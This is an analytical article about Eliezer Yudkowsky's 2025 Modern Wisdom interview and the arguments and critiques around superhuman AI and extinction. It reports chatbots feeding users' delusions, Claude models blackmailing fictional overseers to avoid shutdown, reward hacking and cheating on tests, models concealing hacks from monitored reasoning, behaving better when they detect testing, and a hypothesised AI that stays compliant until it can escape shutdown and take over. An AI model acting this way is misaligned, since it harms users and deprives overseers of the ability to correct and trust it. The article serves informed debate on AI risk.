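# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 interview on the Modern Wisdom podcast

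## The interview, its setting and its reception

"Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All" is episode 1011 of *Modern Wisdom*, a podcast of long interviews hosted by Chris Williamson, and was released on 25 October 2025. The guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who has argued for almost two decades that machines much more intelligent than people would cause human extinction. The audio version runs 1 hour, 37 minutes and 8 seconds, and the YouTube version is about three minutes shorter.

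Shortform's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), a commercial summary of the episode, divides the conversation into four subjects: the dangers of very advanced AI, the difficulty of giving such a system human values, how it could end human life, and the disagreement among AI researchers over how likely any of this is. On the disagreement, Yudkowsky suggested that people who profit from a product can convince themselves it does no harm, citing leaded petrol and cigarettes as precedents.

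### Guest and host

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. According to its appeal for donations (MIRI, 2025), the institute mainly did technical research from 2000 until about 2022 into how people might build smarter-than-human AI without causing a catastrophe. It then turned to warning the public and governments that the race to build such systems was heading for disaster. Yudkowsky is one of about seven full-time members of its communications team, and a separate team works on how governments might stop the race. He therefore came to the interview as an advocate, and his organisation depends on donations from people who take the danger seriously.

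He addressed that suspicion in the interview. According to quotations that an AI system extracted from the episode's transcript, he told Williamson that he would love to be wrong, and that he and others had tried to ensure he could admit a complete mistake at any time without losing his livelihood, though he saw no reason to do so yet. Listeners cannot check this arrangement, and it bears on his motives more than on his argument.

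Williamson was born in Stockton-on-Tees, in north-east England, and spent 14 years promoting nightclubs. He appeared on the first series of the dating show *Love Island* in 2015. According to the BBC's *Chris Williamson* (2022), he found he did not belong there, began listening to long conversations with psychologists and philosophers, and started his own show in 2018. It earned £25 in its first year. During the 2020 lockdown he went to three episodes a week, hired speech and theatre coaches and pursued better-known guests. He is not a technical interviewer, and the show usually covers psychology, health, relationships and self-improvement, so most regular listeners would have heard Yudkowsky's argument without a background in AI.

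Modern Wisdom had 525,000 YouTube subscribers when the BBC profiled its host, Chris Williamson, in October 2022. The show marked four million with a question-and-answer episode on 1 January 2026, about ten weeks after the Yudkowsky interview. By 14 November 2026 it had 4.51 million subscribers and about 1.32 billion total views, according to data from the analytics firm vidIQ cited in Everything-PR's *Chris Williamson PR*. These channel totals give only a loose bound on how many people watched any one episode. Williamson had already discussed AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2024 (no. 803), and he returned to the subject with the technology ethicist Tristan Harris in April 2026 (no. 1079). StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* (2026) transcribes the Harris episode.

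### The book behind the interview

The episode took its title from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, published in the United States on 16 September 2025 and in Britain two days later. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, MIRI described 18 months of preparation and said that many media appearances would follow in the coming weeks. By then the *New York Times* had profiled Yudkowsky, its technology podcast *Hard Fork* had interviewed him, and Soares had appeared on Steve Bannon's *War Room*. On the day of US publication, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris released *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025), a conversation with Yudkowsky and Soares that discussed many of the same topics as Yudkowsky's interview with Williamson five weeks later.

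The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI had asked supporters to buy early, explaining that pre-orders count towards first-week sales, and had suggested extra copies as Christmas presents, so the ranking partly measures how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed. In its accounts of the launch, MIRI has not said how many copies were sold, but it did disclose that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it brought in, which fits MIRI's stated aim of raising an alarm. By MIRI's account, journalists were split, with some calling the book essential and others dismissing it.

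Yudkowsky appeared on *Modern Wisdom* without Soares, his co-author. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of their book, credits Soares with about half the work of making Yudkowsky's polarising and very wordy style readable for a general public. In the interview, Yudkowsky had only Williamson's questions to keep him to the point.

### What the terms mean

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, such as science, engineering, persuasion, planning and writing software, including the software for new AI systems. "Superhuman AI", in the titles of the book and the episode, means the same thing. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

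Alignment is the task of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, including when it has become more capable than they are. Others, such as Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, describe it as keeping the actions of advanced AIs in line with human interests. An AI could in principle meet the first definition but not the second, if a company built it to faithfully pursue the company's own harmful purpose. Yudkowsky is concerned with a more basic difficulty, because he thinks nobody at present could make a superintelligence reliably pursue any chosen goal, good or bad.

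The AI systems most people have used, such as ChatGPT, are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At the outset the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. A training program then feeds the network a stretch of existing text, and the network assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. The program compares this forecast with the fragment that really did come next and computes an error:

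L = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct fragment. If *p* was 0.2, the error is about 1.61. If *p* was 0.5, it is about 0.69, and it falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a slight change would reduce the error, and the program shifts all of them a little that way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L

The symbol θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the error with respect to each of them, and η for the step size. After the program has repeated this over trillions of fragments, the network predicts text very well. It also acquires grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because these all help with prediction.

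Further training turns the predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Developers give the network examples of good answers to learn from. They also have it produce its own answers, which they score using human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether code runs. They then adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies also write documents describing how they want their models to behave. Such a document influences the model as training material, as a basis for scoring or as an instruction at the time of use, but it is not program code that fixes what the model aims at.

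This is what Yudkowsky means by "current methods" and what MIRI means by "grown, not crafted". One listener recalled him comparing AI companies to makers of farm machinery that grows the crop. Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the size of the network, and they understand the training program completely. But the program produces billions of numbers, and researchers can so far explain only parts of what those numbers do.

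### The claim itself

The book's thesis is that if any company or group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like today's techniques and understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI insists that this is not hyperbole.

In the interview, according to the same machine-extracted quotations, Yudkowsky gave a shorter version. He granted that the future is hard to predict, then said that if someone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current methods, everyone will die", and called this a fairly firm prediction. He left out the condition about present understanding, which Soares had kept nine days earlier when answering the same question on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The omission is small, but the longer version leaves more room for hope. It allows that, with a much better science of how neural networks work, a future system could fall outside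 the claim even if engineers still trained it in a broadly familiar way.

Nothing in the thesis gives a date. Nor does it include a forecast that anyone will in fact build a superintelligence, which is easy to miss behind a title as blunt as the episode's. The difference is plain when the risk is written as a product:

P(extinction by superintelligence) = P(someone builds it this way) × P(everyone dies, if someone builds it this way)

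Yudkowsky puts the second factor close to 1. He thinks people can still change the first, and his campaign aims to push it towards zero. An overall estimate of the risk, often called "p(doom)" in the field, does not show which factor someone disagrees with him about. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10 per cent may agree with him entirely about the second factor but expect governments to step in before superintelligence is built, or may be sure that superintelligence is coming but think him badly wrong about what happens next.

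The phrase "anything remotely like" covers ordinary improvements to existing systems, such as larger networks, better data and new rounds of training. It presumably excludes a machine whose goals engineers had specified and verified by some method that does not yet exist. The thesis gives no rule for classifying the many possible designs in between, such as a system trained in the usual way but with tools that let researchers read its goals from its parameters. A critic who expects alignment techniques to improve steadily alongside the models can accept the thesis as written and still reject the alarm, on the ground that nobody will build a superintelligence with the methods of 2025.

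Yudkowsky explained his argument to Williamson in steps. A machine develops preferences of its own that nobody chose. It is more intelligent than people and does not particularly care whether they live. Its intelligence makes it extremely powerful. He said some people have trouble with the first step because they think of a machine as something like a stronger toaster and cannot see how it would threaten anyone.

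### Reception

Few reactions to the episode have been published, and most are from one short discussion on a web forum that Yudkowsky founded, among people who knew his arguments well. The person who started the discussion called the interview the best they had ever seen him communicate the dangers. They credited sharper analogies, a toning down of his unusual mannerisms, and a host who kept the conversation on topic. A second reader agreed that the analogies were easy to follow and believed that he had not mentioned evolution once. A third doubted that the full hour and a half was worth the time and asked for a list of new analogies instead.

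Another commenter, working from memory, replied that Yudkowsky had mainly used analogies from the book, but did not remember reading the farm machinery one there. If that is right, the improvement the first poster noticed lay mostly in how he chose and delivered his material. Readers of the book would have heard little new, though few of Williamson's regular listeners are likely to have read it.

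The remark about evolution is easier to understand in light of Yudkowsky's interview on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast, released ten days earlier. One forum member described Klein as among the mainstream commentators most sympathetic to such concerns, but members of the same forum were much less happy with the interview. They reported that some of the most popular comments under the video called Yudkowsky confusing, too technical and too fond of metaphor. One listener was frustrated for most of the episode because he seemed to answer Klein's questions with analogies that had no obvious connection to them. Another thought he did better than in similar earlier appearances until about halfway through, when Klein suggested that alignment might turn out to be fairly easy and Yudkowsky hardly engaged with the idea. Someone also argued that the comparison with evolution persuades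 only people who already think in evolutionary terms, and that he needed other ways to reach a general audience.

The release dates do not establish which interview Yudkowsky recorded first, so they do not show whether he took the advice. Another forum member suggested, more simply, that he does well in long conversations, where he can fit his analogies to the other person, and badly in shorter ones. The praise for the Williamson interview is consistent with that. Both sets of comments come from a handful of people on one forum, and none of those people measured whether either interview changed anybody's mind.

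In its appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI named five interviews among its favourites for their content: those with Hank Green, *The World Unpacked*, *Breaking Points*, Ezra Klein and Sam Harris. It did not name the *Modern Wisdom* interview, but it presented the five as only some of its favourites, so the omission need not be a judgement. MIRI also wrote that millions of people had seen the authors' interviews and appearances, but gave no separate figure for Williamson's.

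The Klein interview also drew a substantial rebuttal from the computer scientist and author Cal Newport, who spent more than an hour of his podcast on it in *The Case Against Superintelligence*. The *Modern Wisdom* episode seems to have prompted no comparable rebuttal from Williamson or any prominent critic. The serious objections to what Yudkowsky said there come from people responding to the book, his other interviews or his earlier writing.

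## Why a superhuman AI would not share human goals

Yudkowsky's argument about the goals of a superhuman AI rests on four premises:

1. AIs come to have something like preferences.
2. Training grows those preferences without anyone specifying them.
3. Greater intelligence does not make an AI benevolent.
4. With the first AI that is able to kill everyone, people get no chance to correct a mistake.

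Together, the first three imply that a superintelligence built with current methods would probably want something its makers did not intend. The last explains why he does not expect engineers to find and repair the fault the way they do with cars or aircraft.

### Something like a preference

Yudkowsky began with chatbots that people already use. According to the machine-extracted quotations, he told Williamson that some had driven users into "actual insanity". These users talk about spirals and recursion, and try to recruit other people on the chat service Discord to talk to their AIs. He put most weight on how the chatbot responds when somebody tries to help. If a friend tells the user to get some sleep, the chatbot tells the user to ignore the friend as a sceptic and encourages the user to carry on.

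He compared this to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off to keep a room at a set temperature. A thermostat has no feelings about warmth, yet it will bring the room back to the same temperature after someone opens a window. He said the chatbot likewise acts to preserve the state it has produced, and that this is "something like a preference". He admitted that nobody knows whether it is a real internal preference or whether the AI is making plans about it, because people understand very little about what happens inside these systems.

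The admission does little to weaken his argument, which requires only that the machine tend to bring about some outcome and restore it after a disturbance, whether or not it feels anything. But the example may not show even that. A chatbot composes each reply from the conversation so far, and companies train it partly on what human raters like. A chatbot that simply agrees with its user would also side with the user against a worried friend, without steering towards the delusion. If the user began to doubt the delusion, an agreeable chatbot would go along with the doubts, whereas one that defends the delusion would argue against them. Yudkowsky's example fits both explanations because the doubts come from an outsider rather than the user.

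*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested the first half of the example. Eight large language models each went through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, in which a simulated user became steadily more deluded. The models tended to confirm the delusions and rarely challenged them. They offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in about a third of the turns that called for one, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they offered none. The fault therefore occurs in models from more than one company. The study did not score whether a model would argue against outside help, and scripted conversations cannot show how often real users come to harm.

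### The crop and the farm equipment

No company set out to build a chatbot that feeds delusions. Yudkowsky compares AI companies to builders of farm equipment that grows a crop, with the AI as the crop. Engineers can choose different data or a different scoring rule and train another network. But a finished network has no line that specifies its goals, so they cannot change those goals by rewriting one.

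Training also scores only behaviour. Suppose it could produce either of two assistants, one that aims at the user's wellbeing and one that aims at the user's approval. They would give the same answers to almost every ordinary request and earn the same scores, so training would not favour either one. They would differ in unusual cases, such as when a user wants a delusion confirmed. If few such cases came up in training, which assistant the company got would depend largely on chance.

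*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a fuller version of this argument from the book. An AI may learn to do something other than what its makers think they are asking for. The preferences it develops may differ again, and it may satisfy them in unexpected ways once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". This is a much stronger claim than that the preferences are hard to predict. It also requires that only a tiny share of possible goals are ones people could live with, and that training is very bad at producing those goals.

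To support this claim, the book compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and nobody could have predicted from this that people would come to love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which trains a network through repeated small corrections, acts directly on every parameter. They think a human upbringing is a closer parallel. A person raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very reliably come to agree.

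One commenter on the essay replied that developers adjust all those parameters only through a simple scoring rule and a standard update formula, both of which would easily fit into DNA. In practice, the commenter wrote, developers "define some loss functions on vibes and see what works". This is a fair answer to the point about control, since being able to change every parameter is of limited use to developers who do not know what the parameters do.

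The argument is less successful against the comparison between training an AI and raising a child. Large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including moral argument, so training does not pick their preferences at random. But a child is born with a human brain, already disposed to absorb the morals of the people around it, while a neural network starts as random numbers. Nobody yet knows how far human text can make up for that difference, and "vanishingly unlikely" is right only if it makes up for almost none of it.

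### Intelligence and benevolence

According to Shortform, Yudkowsky told Williamson that he had once expected a very smart AI to work out what is right and do it naturally, in which case the accidents of training would not matter. In a comment under the essay by Barnett and colleagues, he dated his change of mind to 2001, when he realised that alignment might need work. He said so to the main backer of his institute, who had been paying for it to charge ahead on AI capabilities.

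The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis in his paper "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, an AI could understand ethics better than any philosopher and use that knowledge only to avoid getting caught. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal.

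The thesis is about what is possible. It allows a superintelligence that wants to cover the planet in machinery, and it equally allows one that is devoted to human welfare. Yudkowsky needs a further claim, about what training is likely to produce:

P(goals that people could live with | current methods) ≈ 0

The orthogonality thesis removes only the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent machine would almost certainly be kind. It does not establish how likely a kind AI is. Someone can fully accept the thesis and still expect developers to train kind AIs, so Yudkowsky's case depends on the argument about farm equipment.

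Some philosophers would reject even the weaker thesis, because they hold that anyone who truly grasps that an act is wrong must have some motive not to do it. According to the machine-written summary of the episode on the website Spoken Goods (2025), Yudkowsky answered that no rule of computation or cognition makes greater intelligence lead to benevolence. He allowed that some people may become nicer as they become smarter, but he saw no guarantee of this in a sociopath or in something as foreign to us as an AI. Clever sociopaths are good evidence that some minds can know what is moral without caring about it, but we can infer little from them about how often this would happen in a machine that learned from human writing.

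He also argued that an AI would not willingly take a pill that gave it human goals. The reasoning is easier to see with a person. Offer a loving parent a pill that would bring perfect contentment and complete indifference to their children. The parent would refuse, despite knowing that they would have no regrets afterwards, because they judge the offer by what they care about now. If U measures how well an AI's present goals are satisfied, the AI takes the pill only if

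E[U | pill] > E[U | no pill]

where E stands for the expected value. After the pill the AI would stop working towards U, so it would normally expect less of it. Greater intelligence would make the AI better at seeing this, and so more reliable in refusing.

The argument does not hold if an AI's present goals include accepting correction from its makers, because taking the pill then serves those goals. This exception matters in practice, but developers would still have to instil that goal, which is also an alignment problem, though perhaps an easier one than instilling everything that people value. Developers also don't need a weak AI's agreement, because the training program changes its parameters regardless. Refusal becomes a problem only when an AI is capable enough to interfere.

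### The first critical try

Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. According to Spoken Goods, he said that people could solve it with unlimited retries, and contrasted it with early aviation, where inventors crashed their machines and injured themselves but humanity carried on and tried again. In his view, the first critical try is the first time that an AI able to kill everyone is running. If the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to build a second.

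Some invented figures, which are not Yudkowsky's, show how a solvable problem can still end in disaster. Suppose that a method of alignment has a 30 per cent chance of working on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it works at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

With one attempt, the probability of success is 0.30, so a field that could expect to succeed almost always under ordinary conditions would usually fail with the same method.

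Barnett and colleagues reply that developers can practise on weaker AIs before the first critical try, as engineers have done with successive versions of cars and planes. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between an AI that is too weak to resist and one that can destroy humanity. Microsoft, they write, is somewhere in between, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, where people can observe problems and fix them. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's language models, which became far more obedient to their users between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

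Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can test ideas on weaker systems, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try". In an online appendix to the book, they consider the possibility that AI improves slowly by imagining people who try to enslave unfriendly dragons. They argue that how quickly the dragons grow up makes little difference, because the fully grown dragons will agree among themselves and burn their keepers. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether a slower childhood would make them safer. They are right that the story assumes the point in dispute, since its dragons are unfriendly from the start and nothing their keepers do changes that.

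Splitting the chance of success into two parts makes the disagreement clearer:

P(success at the critical try) = P(method works on weaker AIs) × P(it still works on the stronger one, if it worked on the weaker)

Practice can bring the first factor close to 1, but if the second is 0.5, the total cannot rise above 0.5. Gradual progress helps with the second factor too, because each new system is only a little stronger than one that people have already studied. But developers cannot fully rehearse the change from an AI that would lose a conflict with humanity to one that would win. An AI with bad goals might have good reason to behave well only until that point.

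Developers may not notice when they reach a point of no return. A commenter on the essay observed that early humans were more intelligent than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until *Homo sapiens* spread havoc across the globe. The commenter understood the book to advise stopping well before the point of no return, which nobody can locate. In the interview, Yudkowsky was pessimistic partly because he thinks AI capabilities are growing much faster than the means of controlling them.

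### Evidence for and against alien goals

Barnett and colleagues also make a more general complaint, which gives their essay its title, that Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory that fits any observation. The book's main chapter on misalignment has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but effectively no empirical research. Meanwhile, millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly talk is poor evidence because companies trained the models to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

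The cookie comparison is too quick. People trust a colleague partly because they know a great deal about human motives in general, and they know much less about what goes on inside a neural network. Still, the complaint has a sound core, which a standard formula brings out:

new odds of alien goals = old odds × P(behaviour | alien goals) / P(behaviour | benign goals)

If companies train every model to be polite, politeness is about equally likely whether or not a model has alien goals, so seeing it hardly changes the odds of such goals. This point favours Yudkowsky. But the book's online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence for "alien drives", including blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, and the delusions he described to Williamson. If misbehaviour raises the odds of alien goals, its absence must lower them at least a little. Yudkowsky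 wrote about this rule in 2007, calling it "conservation of expected evidence".

Barnett and colleagues go further and say that all six kinds of misbehaviour are distinctly human. They point out that people blackmail, flatter and cheat, and that Hitler, whose name one chatbot used, was human. One commenter disagreed, saying that driving users to suicide seems at least somewhat alien. Another thought the question was irrelevant, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. A third replied that this was a different argument from the book's, and that it would justify alarm but not the prediction that everyone will die, because human drives include affection and pity as well as greed.

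Other commenters defended the use of theoretical argument. They argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until AIs are very capable, and by then it would be too late to wait for data. One of them added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. This is a reasonable defence of taking the risk seriously before the evidence is in, but it gives much less support to the confident claim that "everyone will die".

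Yudkowsky also cannot claim much credit for predicting the failures that have already appeared. Another commenter pointed to a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Researchers now use the term reward hacking when a system collects a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers knew of this problem before Yudkowsky wrote about friendly AI, and people who reject his conclusion expect it too.

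A newer case is more directly relevant to the dispute. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. The run was not part of Argon or any other production model. According to the passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a page of brief forum posts, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before.

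If hacks also increased by 26 per cent, silent ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The engineers wanted to reduce cheating, but training instead reduced how often the model mentioned it. Yudkowsky has this kind of gap between scoring and result in mind. Training had penalised certain words, which is enough to explain the result without an alien goal or any intention to deceive. Barnett and colleagues could also fairly cite the episode in support of their view, because Google found the problem in a small system, where it did no damage, and gives it as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

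*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is evidence against the idea that capable models already have a settled drive to escape oversight. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast, because he told Williamson that an AI which still depends on human data centres will avoid giving people cause to switch it off. On his view, a model with bad goals could pass the same tests as a model with good ones. To tell them apart, researchers would need a way to learn a model's goals other than watching its behaviour. Its written reasoning is one of the few they have, but a misplaced penalty was enough to make that reasoning less reliable.

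## Why an indifferent superintelligence would be fatal

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence with almost any unintended goal would kill everyone, even if the goal seemed to give it no reason to hurt anyone, such as caring only about playing chess. In his view, it would do this without malice, because it would have reasons to take over the material world and enough power to do so.

### What very different goals have in common

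The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about that paper, he applied it to a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent being switched off. More computers would improve its play, so it also has a reason to acquire them. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

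Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim instrumental convergence: very different final goals give an agent similar intermediate aims. An intermediate aim M is convergent if

P(G achieved | M) > P(G achieved | not M)

for a wide range of final goals G and a wide range of situations. Bostrom discusses five such aims: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He found the word "drive" misleading. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. In the same way, an AI could protect itself without any fear of death.

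According to the machine-extracted quotations, Yudkowsky told Williamson that an AI in human data centres will behave well while people can switch it off, but will try to end that vulnerability by getting its own hardware. Once it has that hardware, he argued, it gains nothing by behaving well. Bostrom likewise described an AI that cooperates only because this serves its goal, and stops once it expects to do better by destroying humanity.

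There is some evidence that AI models can behave better when they think they are being tested. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some pre-release tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it no longer treated its situation as a test, it behaved worse. In another experiment, they told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. The chess argument predicts this, but Claude had also learned from science fiction in which threatened machines fight back, so it could have been imitating those stories without working out that survival serves its goals.

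Amodei also lists cheating by hacking software environments among the behaviours AI systems have already shown. This is good evidence that companies do not fully control their current models. It is much weaker evidence that models want to survive or own hardware, because a model may hack its environment just to complete its assigned task.

### Three routes to extinction

According to Spoken Goods, Yudkowsky described three ways a superintelligence could cause extinction. People might die as a side effect of what it builds, because it can use them and their surroundings as material, or because they could interfere with it.

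Humans would die as a side effect of the AI's industrial growth. Its factories and power stations would build more of themselves until their heat made the Earth uninhabitable, or until its solar collectors blocked the Sun. One listener recalled that Yudkowsky cited grass, a solar-powered factory that copies itself, to show that such growth is possible.

A rough calculation, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows how much growth this would take. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The number of doublings that separates the two is

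log₂(120,000 / 20) ≈ 12.6

The Earth keeps a steady temperature by radiating as much heat as it receives, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, it radiates like a simple body at about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The ground is warmer because the atmosphere traps heat. If waste heat from machines matched the absorbed sunlight, the planet would have to shed twice as much, and its effective radiating temperature would become

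T = 255 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 303 K

This is a rise of 48 degrees. If the surface warmed by that much, its average temperature would go from about 15 °C to more than 60 °C, and almost nobody could live or grow food there.

Most of the warming would come in the last few doublings of energy use. The rise is little more than one degree after seven doublings and about ten degrees after ten. At 2 per cent growth a year, energy use would take about 440 years to reach the final level, but if it doubled every month it would take about a year. This route is therefore physically possible, but that does not mean an AI could grow fast enough to outrun any human response.

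The calculation also applies only to energy from nuclear reactions or from sunlight collected in space. A self-copying factory that runs on sunlight already reaching the ground, as grass does, adds little heat, because most of that light would have warmed the Earth anyway. Such factories could still kill people by covering farmland.

Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might burn the organic material on the Earth's surface for quick energy, or build things out of the atoms in human bodies. The bodies would be of little use. Burning one releases very roughly half a gigajoule, so burning all eight billion would cover humanity's present energy use for a little over two days. An AI would have far more reason to take soil, forests and metals, and people would die without the first two.

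People could also interfere, either with nuclear weapons or by building a rival superintelligence. The rival matters more, because it could compete for everything the AI wants. The risk of interference gives an AI a reason to act early, before it has covered the planet in factories, and Yudkowsky mentioned biological and other advanced weapons that it might use. But it could also stop people from interfering by destroying their weapons and computer-chip factories, which would leave many of them alive. An AI that placed no value on human life would choose whichever method took fewer resources or was more certain to work, and the argument does not establish that this would always be killing everyone.

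Yudkowsky compared humanity's position with that of orangutans. Most people bear orangutans no ill will and would prefer them to thrive in the wild, "but we've got to have our palm oil plantations". The comparison shows that indifference is enough to destroy a habitat. It illustrates extinction less well, because orangutans still exist, in part thanks to a minority of people who care about them and pay to protect them. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI would have no comparable minority that cared about humans.

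He also does not expect an AI to keep people because they are useful. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their book, he and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it did need humans, it would breed the most symmetrical ones and keep them using as few resources as possible, much as egg producers treat hens. The argument works well against plans to make an AI safe by having it value truth or beauty, since free and healthy people are unlikely to be the best means to either. It does not apply to an AI that values people for their own sake.

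### How large the gap in power might be

Yudkowsky asked Williamson to imagine an Aztec on the coast who sees a ship approaching that is bigger than any his people could build. Someone works out how many men could fit on board and decides that the Aztec warriors could defeat them. Someone else wonders whether people with better ships might also have better weapons, such as a stick that makes a noise and knocks a man over. The others ask where he got that idea, because none of them knows how to make such a stick. In another version, people in 1825 waiting beside a portal to 2025 expect only a few soldiers to fit through it, but a tank comes out.

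These stories are good replies to anyone who won't worry until Yudkowsky explains exactly how an AI would win. The Aztecs' failure to imagine a gun did not make guns impossible, and one sign of superior engineering is a reason to expect others. But the stories cannot show how large the gap between people and a superintelligence would be. Listeners already know about guns and tanks, so the worried Aztec will inevitably seem wise. The visitors also bring weapons their own society has already made, while an AI would have to start with the factories of its own time.

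The real conquest of the Aztecs also only partly fits the story. The Spanish depended heavily on smallpox and many thousands of local allies. They destroyed an empire, but more than a million people still speak its language. The conquest is better evidence for a loss of control than for extinction, though it suggests that a newcomer with few soldiers can win by recruiting some of the people it means to rule.

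Yudkowsky's point about speed doesn't depend on unknown technology. He described a film of a train arriving at a subway station, slowed down about a thousand times, in which the people barely move. We would all look that slow to a mind that thought a thousand times faster than a human. It would do about 2.7 years' worth of thinking in one day. Amodei gives a lower range for the powerful AI he expects, 10 to 100 times human speed, and adds that the physical world may slow it down.

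A simple formula shows how much that could matter. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Suppose thinking takes nine-tenths of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the rest. With *s* = 1,000, the project is only about ten times faster, because the waiting takes as long as before. An AI could shorten the waiting by choosing better experiments or running many at once, but its advantage in making things would still be less than a thousandfold.

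### From a motive to everyone's death

People who take this argument seriously still disagree about how much it proves. The careers charity 80,000 Hours announced its video about the book in March 2026 in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*. The video's host, who interviewed Soares for five hours, found the book compelling and came away more worried. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), agrees that there is a significant chance of extinction but does not share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. He thinks people might design a superintelligence to be humble and cautious, and that a superintelligence could be a worthy descendant of humanity.

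Instrumental convergence gives an AI some reason to take what people need. A simple condition shows what else must be true before it acts on that reason:

B > C + V

Here B is what the AI's goals gain if it takes what people need to live, or removes them as a threat. C is the downside of doing so, including the risk of failure, and V is the value its goals place on people staying alive. Yudkowsky expects B to be large for a superintelligence, and C and V to be almost zero.

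The condition assumes that an AI weighs outcomes in this way, and Amodei doubts that it must. He thinks people who predict certain doom mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof and assume that an AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers find that models instead learn many humanlike characters from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to approach a task, so it need not work out for itself that power would help.

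Amodei's alternative is not especially reassuring. He thinks a model might conclude that it should exterminate people because they eat animals, or might simply have a power-hungry character. He calls this a real risk but denies that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. He accepts that a data centre full of AI geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about motive. As the head of an AI company, he has a financial interest in the answer but also better access to the evidence than most critics.

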